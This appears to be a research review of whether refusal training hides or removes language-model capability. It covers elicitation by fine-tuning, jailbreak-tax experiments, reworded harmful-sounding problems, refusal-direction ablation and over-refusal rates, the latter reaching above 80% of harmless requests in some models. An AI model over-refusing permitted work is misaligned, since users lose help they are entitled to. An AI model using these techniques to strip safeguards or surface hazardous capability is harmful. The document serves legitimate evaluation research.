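A base model that scores at chance even with a good few-shot prompt may need only a modest amount of training to do the task. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and the result depends on how much of it the tester does. Training on a few hundred examples of answer format still counts as eliciting a capability, while training on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions is closer to teaching it. No sharp line separates the two, so a study should report the number and content of its training examples along with the score.

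### Training every model before the test

Train-before-test turns this into a general method. The tester gives all models the same practice before comparing them, instead of asking which have had more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied it to 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 training examples, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

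To see whether this made the results more consistent, they measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of pairs in the same order after training, compared with 76% before.

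The models included both base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which makes the results directly relevant here. In the ranking that Zhang's team uses to illustrate question answering, several such pairs start far apart:

| Model | Rank without extra training (base / instruction-tuned) | Rank after the same training (base / instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
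| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 / 24 | 3 / 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 / 15 | 5 / 9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4 / 20 | 8 / 24 |

The ranks are approximate because the team rearranged models whose scores were too close to separate. Without the extra training, a reader could conclude that post-training had damaged the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. After it, the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model rank next to each other, so the instruction-tuned versions had probably lost little knowledge and were answering in a form that scored poorly on the test. Gemma 7B is an exception, as its two versions stayed 16 places apart. Either its post-training reduced what it could do, or this amount of fine-tuning wasn't enough to bring it back.

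### A version that needs no training set

Many tests have no suitable practice material. AIME has no official training set, and writing one for a medical or biological test would require experts. The choice of material also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

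Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model practises on that question and gets a reward for correct answers, which teaches it the expected format. In the second stage, it practises on the test questions without their answers. It writes several responses to each question, and the program rewards those that match the most common answer. If five of eight responses to the train problem give 16:15, two give 16:05 and one gives 15:35, the five get the reward. The first stage is needed because a model that doesn't understand the task may produce no sensible majority.

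Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of reasoning models that other teams had fine-tuned from it. In the published results, the fine-tuned models led their base model by an average of 27 points. After every model went through the two stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model kept its lead, which agrees with Yue's finding that distillation adds something reinforcement learning usually doesn't.

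The base model caught up with its rivals after receiving a form of the training that had produced many of them. Apart from one example, it never saw a correct answer during this training, so it can't have learned new mathematics from an answer key. It had to become more consistent at finding solutions it could already find. In Yue's terms, the method lets a base model solve in one attempt some of the problems that used to take it many.

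Training on the test questions could also have inflated the scores. Wang and Heckel therefore trained models on one half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. The result varied by less than a point depending on which single solved question was used. However, the method reinforces whatever answer is most common, so where a model usually makes the same mistake, training will make it more likely to repeat it.

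### What equal training does to a base–chat comparison

Giving both models the same further training helps with differences that prompting can't fix. The base model gets practice that the chat model already got in post-training, so any remaining difference in performance is more likely to reflect real capability. The training can also correct for a chat model that answers in an awkward format.

Train-before-test may remove the refusals that the comparison is meant to study. Further training often weakens refusals, even if the material is as harmless as the mathematics problems that Maini and colleagues used. Thousands of examples in which the model always answers the question could easily have the same effect. None of the train-before-test experiments described here was designed to measure this.

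Suppose a base model and its chat version take a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology before and after the same practice on harmless questions:

| | Base model | Chat model | Chat model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| After practice | 75% | 75% | 0% |

Before practice, the chat model refused 60 of every 100 questions and got 30 of the other 40 right, which is 75% of those it answered. A tester who saw only the scores after practice would miss these refusals and conclude that refusal training had no effect. The scores after practice suggest that the chat model is no less capable than the base model, but before practice its refusals kept 45 points of that capability from the user. Comparing the chat model with the base model before practice would have suggested a gap of only 15 points.

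Testers who use this method should therefore count refusals before and after the training. They should also choose practice questions that share the test's format but not its subject, since practice on hazardous biology would teach the models that subject. Dominguez-Olmedo's results suggest this can work, because practice on other multiple-choice tests evened out the scores on ARC and HellaSwag.

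The version with majority voting needs extra care on dangerous questions, because one line in the grading program could determine whether it strengthens or removes the chat model's refusals. If the program counts "I can't help with that" as an answer and most responses are refusals, it rewards refusing, and the model will refuse even more. If the program ignores responses without an answer, it rewards only attempts, and refusals will probably fade.

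## Does refusal training remove capability or only hide it?

In the experiments where researchers already knew what a model could do, refusal training mostly hid the capability and left it in the weights. But some safety training lowers scores on harmless mathematics and science questions, sometimes by more than half. Part of that drop may come from refusals or shorter reasoning. The size of the drop depends heavily on the training data and probably also on how much the training changes the weights.

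### The answer behind a refusal

Zahraei and colleagues tried to find out what a model would have answered if it hadn't refused. The 864 questions they put to 26 models come from two surveys, the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, with 1.53 million responses from people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The questions ask for a value on a scale, so the team could score a model's answer for a country against the average answer of the people there:

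agreement = 1 − |model's answer − human average| / length of the scale

A refusal contains no such value, but at the first token of the reply the model still gives a little probability to each value on the scale, even if a word like "Sorry" is far more likely. The team divides each of these probabilities by their total, as Plečko's team did with answer letters, and uses the results to calculate an expected answer.

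Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4, and the four values have probabilities of 2%, 3%, 4% and 1%, while the other 90% goes to words that open a refusal. Dividing each value's probability by their 10% total gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, so the expected answer is 2.4. If the human average is 2.1, the agreement is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. On questions that the models did answer, the value with the highest probability matched the written answer 92.5% of the time.

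The main result comes from 29 questions on topics that safety training often targets, such as the acceptance of homosexuality and attitudes to domestic violence. Agreement with the human data was 0.718 where the models refused and 0.690 where they answered, and 19 of the 23 post-trained models showed the same pattern. Zahraei's team concludes that the models still encode a reasonable answer when they refuse, and that post-training only blocks it.

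The lead of 0.718 over 0.690 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models refused and answered different mixes of questions. They refused questions about LGBTQ+ people most often, but were fairly accurate when they answered them. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but got many wrong. So the refused group probably contains more of the questions that models do well on.

Averaging also helps the refused group. If a model writes 1 half the time and 3 half the time, and the human average is 2, each written answer is off by one point, but the expected answer is exactly right. The team points out that a general flaw in the method should affect all questions, yet the gap is absent on the 788 moderately sensitive ones. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out a difference in topics within the 29.

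A score of 0.718 is also not especially high. A model that always chose the middle of the scale would score at least 0.5, because it could never be off by more than half the scale's length.

The team's interventions are more convincing. When they suppressed the refusal direction in a model's internal activity, the model wrote the answer that its probabilities had indicated. They also paired versions of the same question that named different countries, one that the model answered and one that it refused. Copying internal activity from the answered version into the refused one changed the model's decision in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying in the opposite direction changed it in 7 of 48. However, the copying experiment covered only one model and eight of the 29 questions.

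### More refusals at each training stage

The OLMo 3 checkpoints provide another test. The 32-billion-parameter model refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after instruction tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Agreement on the questions it still answered was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those three stages. If the later stages had erased what the model knew about these countries, its remaining answers should have got worse. But the model answered fewer questions at each later stage, so the average could miss losses on the questions it stopped answering.

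A model that declines more survey questions also doesn't necessarily refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through its training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the final conversation model and 7.6% in the final reasoning model. But the DPO stage, which made the larger OLMo decline more opinion questions, raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the conversation and reasoning models.

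Zahraei and colleagues found that readings for single questions shifted when they reversed the scale or relabelled its options, so they use only averages over many questions. They also repeated the analysis on a broader set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as the most sensitive. On these questions, in most instruction-tuned models, the spread of probabilities behind a refusal still resembled the spread of human answers, but the lead in average agreement disappeared. The team thinks the effect is confined to the topics that safety training targets, but the result would look much the same if the original lead had depended on the choice of the 29 questions.

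The method has a more basic limit for dangerous capabilities, because it relies on the whole answer being a single token from a short list. If a task requires a working program or a ten-step procedure, the first token's probabilities don't show whether the model could have completed it.

### Refusals planted on purpose

With ordinary chat models, nobody knows exactly what the model would have scored without refusal training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making finished chat models refuse questions on harmless subjects. The models had answered these questions before, so the team could measure their original scores directly.

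They made Llama 3.1 models refuse either mathematics or biology, in two ways. One was a standing instruction in the prompt not to answer questions on the subject. The other was refusal training on 8,790 mathematics examples or 9,998 biology examples, each pairing a question with a refusal. The wording of the refusals varied, so that the model wouldn't learn a single sentence. The results for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, were:

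| Llama 3.1 model | Original score | Refusals with the instruction | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 82.1% | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| 70B | 93.9% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 405B | 95.1% | 78.3% | – |

Assuming the trained 8-billion-parameter model was as accurate as before on the few questions it still answered, its score fell from 82.1% to about 4%. Someone who saw only the lower score would think the model could hardly do arithmetic.

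Scores on other subjects barely moved. After the 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse mathematics, its accuracy on 1,425 questions in the social sciences and humanities rose from 83.6% to 84.6%. In the version that learned to refuse biology, accuracy on the easiest MATH problems fell from 88.5% to 87.0%. Nikolić's team considers neither difference significant, and with 1,425 questions, a one-point change is well within chance.

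To test the models on the subject they had been trained to refuse, the researchers retrained them on ordinary questions with proper answers. The models answered again and largely kept their original accuracy in both mathematics and biology. This is good evidence that refusal training had hidden the capability rather than removed it, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that had lost some mathematics could have relearned part of it from the new training. Cancelling the standing instruction also restored the full score, as expected, since the instruction never changed the weights.

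Prompting a model to get past its refusals would be a poor control because it can lower accuracy, as Nikolić and colleagues found. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss is smaller in the strongest models.

The planted refusals cover one subject completely, so the model can learn a simple rule without changing its other behavior. Commercial refusal training has to teach the model to separate harmful from harmless requests within the same subject, and it takes place alongside much other training. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can hide nearly all of a capability, but not that every company's training leaves capability intact.

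### The same problem in two disguises

Nikolić's team also devised a test that uses a model's existing refusals. They had GPT-4o reword GSM8K problems so that they sounded harmful while the numbers and the logic stayed the same. A problem of this kind might start as:

> A baker sells 12 loaves a day at $3 each. How much does she earn in five days?

In the harmful-sounding version, an arms smuggler sells 12 rifles a day at $3 each. The answer is still $180, but a chat model may refuse to give it.

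Rewording a problem can make it harder for reasons unrelated to refusal, either by garbling it or by making it unlike the problems the model was trained on. So the team also wrote a fanciful version of each problem, in which, for example, a wizard sells 12 dragon eggs. This version is as strange as the harmful-sounding one but contains nothing to refuse. The team kept a harmful-sounding problem only if the model had solved the fanciful version.

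Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the math problems reworded to sound harmful. It had solved the original versions, so a lack of mathematical skill can't explain these refusals. But the 92.8% doesn't estimate how often the model refuses such problems in general, because when it answered a reworded problem, the team tried again with another harmful topic, up to five times.

The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 95.1% on the original problems but only 52.0% on the fanciful versions, so the rewording alone lowered its score by about 43 points. A tester who compared the original problems directly with the harmful-sounding ones would have blamed refusal training for that drop.

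The same design could work for other subjects where the harmful element is superficial. It is of little use for questions whose answers are dangerous, since a harmless version would test different knowledge.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

The strongest evidence that safety training can damage capability comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the examples five times. This model, which has 32 billion weights, had already learned to reason but had received no safety training since.

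The study compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other set, a sample from the SafeChain dataset, the model reasons at length before it replies. The table gives accuracy on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500, along with the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
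|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short, fixed refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but cut its average accuracy by about half, below its score before it learned to reason. The longer examples lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests.

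Two other reasoning models showed the same trade-off on GPQA. Training on the short refusals lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point and the other model's by eight. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang's team suggests that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. But the DeepSeek model also became only a little safer.

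Researchers use "safety tax" to mean different things. Zahraei and colleagues use it for the gap between refusal rates on sensitive and benign questions, which was 11.5 points for their instruction-tuned models (23.9% versus 12.4%). This gap can widen without any loss of accuracy.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the term as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Later results contradict this. *ACTR* (2026), a method for making a model's reasoning and final answers safe in several languages, raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on multilingual school mathematics from 85.0% to 89.2%, while its score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at about 55%.

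### How much of the tax consists of refusals?

Any refusals of harmless mathematics problems count towards the tax, and the averages in *Safety Tax* don't separate them from wrong answers.

Several signs in a smaller experiment suggest that missing answers, as well as wrong ones, lowered the scores. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on about 1,000 examples from each of three safety datasets. The model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 40.7% with STAR-1 and 21.1% with R1-ACT. Its MATH-500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2% with DirectRefusal.

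After training on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test on which most questions have ten options. Random guessing would score about 10%, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but still chose an option each time should have done better. Many of the R1-ACT model's replies must have lacked an answer the grader could read.

The grading seems to have missed correct answers from ordinary models too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training of this kind, scored only 19.2% on MATH-500 in the same set-up, whereas Hassid's team got 61.8% from the corresponding base model with lenient answer extraction. If safety training changed how the model presents its final answer, that alone could have lowered its score by many points.

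Some of the missing answers were probably refusals. When Xie's team read the trained models' replies to harmless requests, they found many stock lines such as "I should not answer this question". They also attribute to these lines the fact that the models' replies to the MATH-500 problems shared so few words with the original model's.

Shorter reasoning could account for another part of the loss. Each DirectRefusal example shows the model a brief thought and then a reply, so the model may learn to be brief everywhere. After this training, the DeepSeek model in *Safety Tax* scored 40.4% on GPQA, exactly the score of the model it was built from, before that model was trained to reason. The exact match is partly luck, but a score of about that level would be expected if the model had stopped reasoning at length. In that case, making the model write out more steps might restore the skill, and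 the training would have hidden it rather than removed it.

The largest reported losses, of 30 to 40 points, probably overestimate how much capability refusal training removed, but this evidence doesn't show that it removed none.

### Over-refusal and lost accuracy can come apart

If over-refusal and lost capability were the same problem, they should rise and fall together. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured both after applying several safety recipes to Qwen3 models. It measured over-refusal on the harmless part of XSTest, which contains requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The table shows results for the model with 1.7 billion weights. Reasoning is the average score on four tests, and harmful answers were measured on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

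| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.2% | 64.9% | 36.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 61.6% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeChain | 1.6% | 60.9% | 57.5% |
| STAR-1 | 10.8% | 65.0% | 7.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 2.0% | 64.4% | 9.6% |

DirectRefusal made the model refuse more than 60% of harmless requests, but the model's reasoning score fell by less than a point. SafeChain hardly changed the refusal rate, yet the reasoning score fell by four points, and the model also gave more harmful answers on this test. So refusals are unlikely to explain the drop in reasoning score under SafeChain. The drop could be a real loss of ability or a change in how the model writes its solutions. About two thirds of it comes from a ten-point fall on AIME, which has only 30 problems, but scores on GPQA and MATH-500 also fell by three to four points.

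Larger models over-refused less after the same training. DirectRefusal raised the over-refusal rate from 5.2% to 83.6% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.8% to 32.0% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest of the three models was also the only one whose reasoning score fell noticeably, from 45.0% to 40.6%.

A developer's own chat model can refuse many harmless requests and still score higher than its base model on capability benchmarks. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares versions of Apertus, the open Swiss model. The base model refused 2.1% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test, and the official chat version refused 82.6%. The chat version also scored higher on MMLU (61.6%, compared with 60.1% for the base model) and GSM8K (63.3%, compared with 49.9%).

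These results make sense if the refusals depend on alarming words. School mathematics contains few such words, so a model can refuse most of XSTest and still answer nearly every mathematics problem, but a test of dangerous biology is full of them. Good scores on harmless benchmarks therefore suggest that safety training left general ability intact, but they don't show how often the model will refuse questions on the biology test. A high over-refusal rate is also not evidence of lost capability.

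### The order of training

The same two kinds of refusal training can leave a model's scores almost unchanged or lower them sharply, depending on which comes first. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They used one dataset to teach models to decline questions the models can't answer, which they call knowledge-based refusal. They used another to teach the models to decline requests they shouldn't answer. This second dataset was also designed to discourage refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

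The experiments started with three chat models and used the two datasets in both orders and mixed together. Each cell gives the MMLU score, the GSM8K score and the share of harmless XSTest requests refused, all in percent.

| Refusal training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.9 / 65.5 / 26.4 | 69.0 / 62.6 / 35.3 | 71.2 / 47.6 / 82.8 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 / 42.3 / 59.6 | 70.8 / 37.5 / 54.8 | 65.2 / 45.2 / 68.6 |
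| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 / 66.6 / 15.2 | 70.5 / 70.1 / 18.2 | 69.6 / 51.8 / 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 / 35.3 / 74.8 | 61.5 / 60.2 / 65.8 | 60.3 / 45.3 / 84.2 |
| Both mixed | 55.4 / 52.3 / 16.0 | 64.3 / 61.6 / 22.4 | 62.5 / 46.3 / 35.8 |

All three models kept roughly their original scores when safety training came last. When it came first, they lost 7 to 16 points on MMLU, and Llama's GSM8K score fell by 30 points.

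The Llama results also suggest that refusal training hid the model's mathematical ability rather than removing it. Knowledge-based refusal training alone cut the model's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 42.3%. Safety training afterwards brought the score back to 66.6%, although it was meant to teach the model which requests to refuse, not how to do mathematics. The model can hardly have relearned 24 points' worth of mathematics from that. More likely, it had started to decline problems it could solve, and the safety training made it answer again. The Qwen model's score also fell after the first kind of training and recovered after the second.

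Son's team counted refusals separately on TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. When Llama had its safety training first, its correct answers fell from 63.1% of all questions to 42.2%. Its wrong answers fell from 19.8% to 8.3%, and its refusals rose from 17.2% to 49.5%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 76% to 84%. So the model was mostly withholding answers on this test, including many it used to get right. The results don't include a refusal count for MMLU, so the 16-point drop there remains unexplained.

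Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answering in general if it comes first. A simpler possibility is that the last dataset has the most influence. The damaging order ends with examples that teach the model to say it doesn't know, while the other order ends with examples that include harmless requests it should answer.

The refusal figures for Gemma may be unreliable. According to the table, the model refused 82.8% of harmless requests before any added training, but only 78.0% of harmful ones in the same test. A working chat model should refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so the prompts or the grading may have been at fault.

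### Which recipes cause a loss

Safety training seems to do the most damage when the data looks unlike the model's own writing. Xie and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model rewrite the reasoning and answers in each safety dataset in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Compared with training on the original examples, this raised the average reasoning score from 18.5% to 48.7% with DirectRefusal, from 21.1% to 42.3% with R1-ACT, and from 40.7% to 44.1% with STAR-1. Safety scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. The reasoning scores were still 9 to 16 points below the model's original 57.8%.

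A further experiment varied how many of 600 examples were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. But in a separate experiment on the amount of data, accuracy was 16.4% in what seems to be the same condition (600 examples, none rewritten). Single training runs may therefore differ by more than ten points, so small differences between recipes mean little.

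Rewriting changes the variety of the data as well as its style. DirectRefusal repeats one fixed piece of reasoning, and a thousand paraphrases of it are more varied. The benefit could come from that variety as much as from the familiar style. In that case, it would be smallest for datasets that were already varied. Xie's team doesn't separate these two effects.

Lee and colleagues go further and have the model write all its own safety examples. For harmful requests, they tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, and collect its responses. For harmless requests, they collect its normal answers. They keep only the responses of either kind that a separate safety model accepts, and train the model on these without the added instruction.

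Their mathematical argument explains why this should preserve capability. Let p be the model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt, and let α be the share of its own responses that the safety filter accepts. Let p⁺ be the same probabilities restricted to accepted responses, and r any other set of safe responses to train on. The distance between r and the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), is

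KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the distance the model must move to become safe. The second is zero only if the training responses have the same distribution as the model's own safe responses. Responses from another model add to the distance, even if that model is better.

If the filter accepts a fraction α of the model's answers to harmless prompts, the expected score of the training responses differs from the model's own expected score by at most 1 − α. For example, if the filter accepts 99% of the model's answers to mathematics problems, the difference is at most one percentage point. This bound applies to the training responses, which the trained model may not reproduce exactly.

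The strength of the training probably also matters. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-32B lost 31 points in *Safety Tax*, but the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost less than one in Lee's experiments. Huang's team adjusted all the weights, while Lee's team trained a small number of added weights and used a learning rate one fifth as high. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Xie's results are consistent with this explanation, and they show that safety can improve greatly without a measurable loss of reasoning ability. With rewritten examples and a similarly light method, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%.

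The rest of the training data also matters. When developers train a model only on refusals of harmful requests, it has no examples of when to answer. Xie's team saw this with R1-ACT. After training on the full dataset, which includes harmless requests, the model refused 18.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. After training on only ten of the dataset's examples, all of them harmful, it refused 56.2%.

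The results for Apertus suggest that general training data can protect accuracy in the same way. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, instruction tuning and DPO with safety examples alone lowered the base model's MMLU score from 60.1% to 47.0%. When the instruction tuning also covered general requests, the score was 58.9%. But training on safety examples alone raised the newer Apertus 1.5's score from 54.1% to 58.1%.

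Developers can also add the safety data earlier, between pretraining and post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does this and reports that the model maintained its general performance. Most of the safety gain remained after instruction tuning on purely general data. As with SafeLM, the checkpoint a tester uses as the base model may then already have had safety training.

Developers may be using far more refusal data than they need. Xie's team used ten examples from STAR-1 to raise the average safety score from 38.3% to 98.2%, almost the same as with 1,000. Ten examples can't teach a model much about what is dangerous, so it must already have been able to recognise most harmful requests. The same ten examples also made the model refuse 69.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, none of which it had refused before.

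## Which third model separates refusal training from the rest of post-training?

To isolate the effect of refusal training, a tester needs a third model that matches the chat model in everything except its refusals. Even OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages, don't include one, so somebody has to make it. The possible controls keep different things the same:

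| Third model | What it shares with the chat model | What may differ besides refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, post-trained without refusal examples | Base model, training method, all other data | Amount of data, and any refusals hidden in the rest of it |
| Developer's helpful-only model | Base model and usually much of the post-training | Side effects of the training that removed refusals |
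| Chat model altered afterwards to refuse less | All of the original post-training | Damage from the alteration |

### Training one base model twice

A researcher who has a base model and the post-training data can train the model once with the refusal examples and once without them. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which the team instruction-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on its full dataset, then repeated the training without the safety examples.

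| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Average of all eleven tests except safety | 57.1 | 56.5 |

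The published overall averages are 60.1 with the safety data and 58.0 without it, but the gap shrinks to 0.6 points when the safety score is excluded from both. Five runs of the full recipe with different random seeds stayed within 0.3 points of each other on the overall average, so the 0.6 may not be pure chance. It could come from the size of the dataset rather than the content of the safety examples, because removing them shrank the dataset by about an eighth, and the team's models generally improved as the dataset grew.

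This is good evidence that Tülu's safety examples barely lower the model's scores on ordinary tests. But at some model sizes, a single pair of runs wouldn't be enough. Three 70-billion-parameter runs of the same recipe had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so variation between runs could easily hide a real two-point effect.

The experiment covers only instruction tuning. Tülu's preference data also contains safety prompts, and a full control would leave them out of every stage. The version without safety examples still scored 74.7 on safety, so it presumably kept refusing many harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the remaining answers, and training on them may have made the model more cautious. The base model may also have refused some requests before any tuning.

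To study a dangerous capability, a tester would ask both versions the hazardous questions and subtract one score from the other. If the two versions score the same on ordinary tests of harmless subjects but differ on hazardous ones, withheld answers are the most likely reason.

Refusal training may reduce capability more in other recipes than in Tülu's, and it did in one of the training orders that Son and colleagues tried. For their main experiments, they chose the order that best preserved general capability. That suits a study of how refusals work inside a model, but it also means that a published refusal-trained model may be the best of several attempts. Tülu's developers likewise adjusted their data over many rounds to get good benchmark scores, so their result shows that refusal training can reduce capability very little, but it may not be typical.

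### Filtering refusals out of open data

Refusals are sometimes mixed into ordinary training data, so a researcher can't always remove them by leaving out a separate safety dataset. In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary data for refusals. They wanted a model that could grade other models' answers under any safety policy, which a model with a strong tendency to refuse does badly.

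The team started with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base model. For instruction tuning they used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a classifier to find refusals and cut every conversation at the first one. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a set of paired answers, and dropped each pair in which the preferred answer was a refusal. They kept pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal, because those train the model not to refuse. They also used GPT-4o mini to write new refusals to serve as worse answers.

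The comparison model went through the same two stages with the unfiltered data:

| Test | Unfiltered data | Refusals filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 53.0% | 15.1% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| GSM8K | 63.2% | 66.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.7% | 26.8% |
| IFEval | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| MT-Bench (rated conversations) | 7.70 | 7.29 |

The refusal rate comes from four sets of requests, two of which include harmless requests that sound harmful. Filtering removed most refusals and left the capability scores roughly unchanged. The three-point gain on GSM8K could be due to chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. The GPQA result is weak evidence that capability was preserved, because both models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which left little room for a loss to show.

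The filter may also have removed much more than refusals. The classifier labelled 832,858 of 1.96 million WildChat turns (42%) as refusals, a surprisingly high share for a version of the dataset with toxic conversations already removed. The classifier was trained on judgements about harmful requests and may have mislabelled many ordinary replies. The two models therefore differ in the amount and variety of their training data as well as in refusals. A better control would replace each deleted example with a harmless one of similar length.

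Refusals also changed during DPO, which wasn't designed as safety training. With unfiltered data, the model's refusal rate fell from 71.0% of the requests after instruction tuning to 53.0%. In UltraFeedback, pairs in which only the worse answer refuses outnumber pairs in which only the better one does by more than two to one, so training on it discourages refusing. But in the larger OLMo 3, DPO doubled refusals of sensitive survey questions. A tester therefore can't assume that only safety training changes refusals.

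### Answers the filter changes by accident

The filter also removes a different kind of refusal, replies such as "I don't know who won that prize." Ko and colleagues measured the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The unfiltered model left 20.0% of the questions unanswered, and the filtered model left 2.4%. Both were right on fewer than 5% of the questions they attempted. As a share of all questions, correct answers rose from about 3.7% to 4.6% with filtering, and wrong answers rose from about 76% to 93%.

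The extra answers were therefore nearly all wrong. But guessing earns points on a four-option test, so a filtered model that guessed on an additional 17.6% of the questions would score about 4.4 points higher than the chat model without knowing anything more. A tester who attributed the whole gap to safety refusals would overstate their effect. To avoid this, the filter should remove only refusals of harmful requests and keep honest admissions of ignorance, but Ko's classifier couldn't do that.

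Refusal training can also change a model's answer when the model cannot refuse. Ko's team collected 196 pairs of responses in which one was more helpful and the other was safer. Each model had to pick the better response, and the program accepted only A or B as an answer. The model trained on unfiltered data picked the more helpful response in 30.1% of pairs, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on filtered data. Guessing would be expected to give 50%.

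So the unfiltered model systematically chose the safer answer rather than choosing at random. Log-likelihood scoring and other forced-choice tests keep refusals out of the results, but preferences that came with refusal training may still affect them. This task involves judging quality, so the effect could be much smaller on factual questions with one right answer.

Altering a finished chat model to refuse less avoids repeating its post-training, but the alteration can itself greatly reduce capability. One altered model in Ko's comparison scored 23.4% on GSM8K, down from 63.2%.

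### Refusal training is not one fixed treatment

Two developers can add refusals to the same base model and get very different results, and *Refuse without Refusal* shows how much depends on the refusals' wording. The researchers trained four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The harmful requests in the safety examples were always the same, but the responses contained a stock refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both.

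The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest with both parts and 71% with the explanation alone. It complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests in either case. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 71% to 44%. The fixed phrase seems to have become a cue for the warning that followed it in training.

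All these models were trained on safety data, so the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of refusal training as a whole. It does show that the size of this effect depends on the dataset. An outsider who trains a base model with and without their own refusal data measures the effect of that data, which could differ from the effect of a developer's data.

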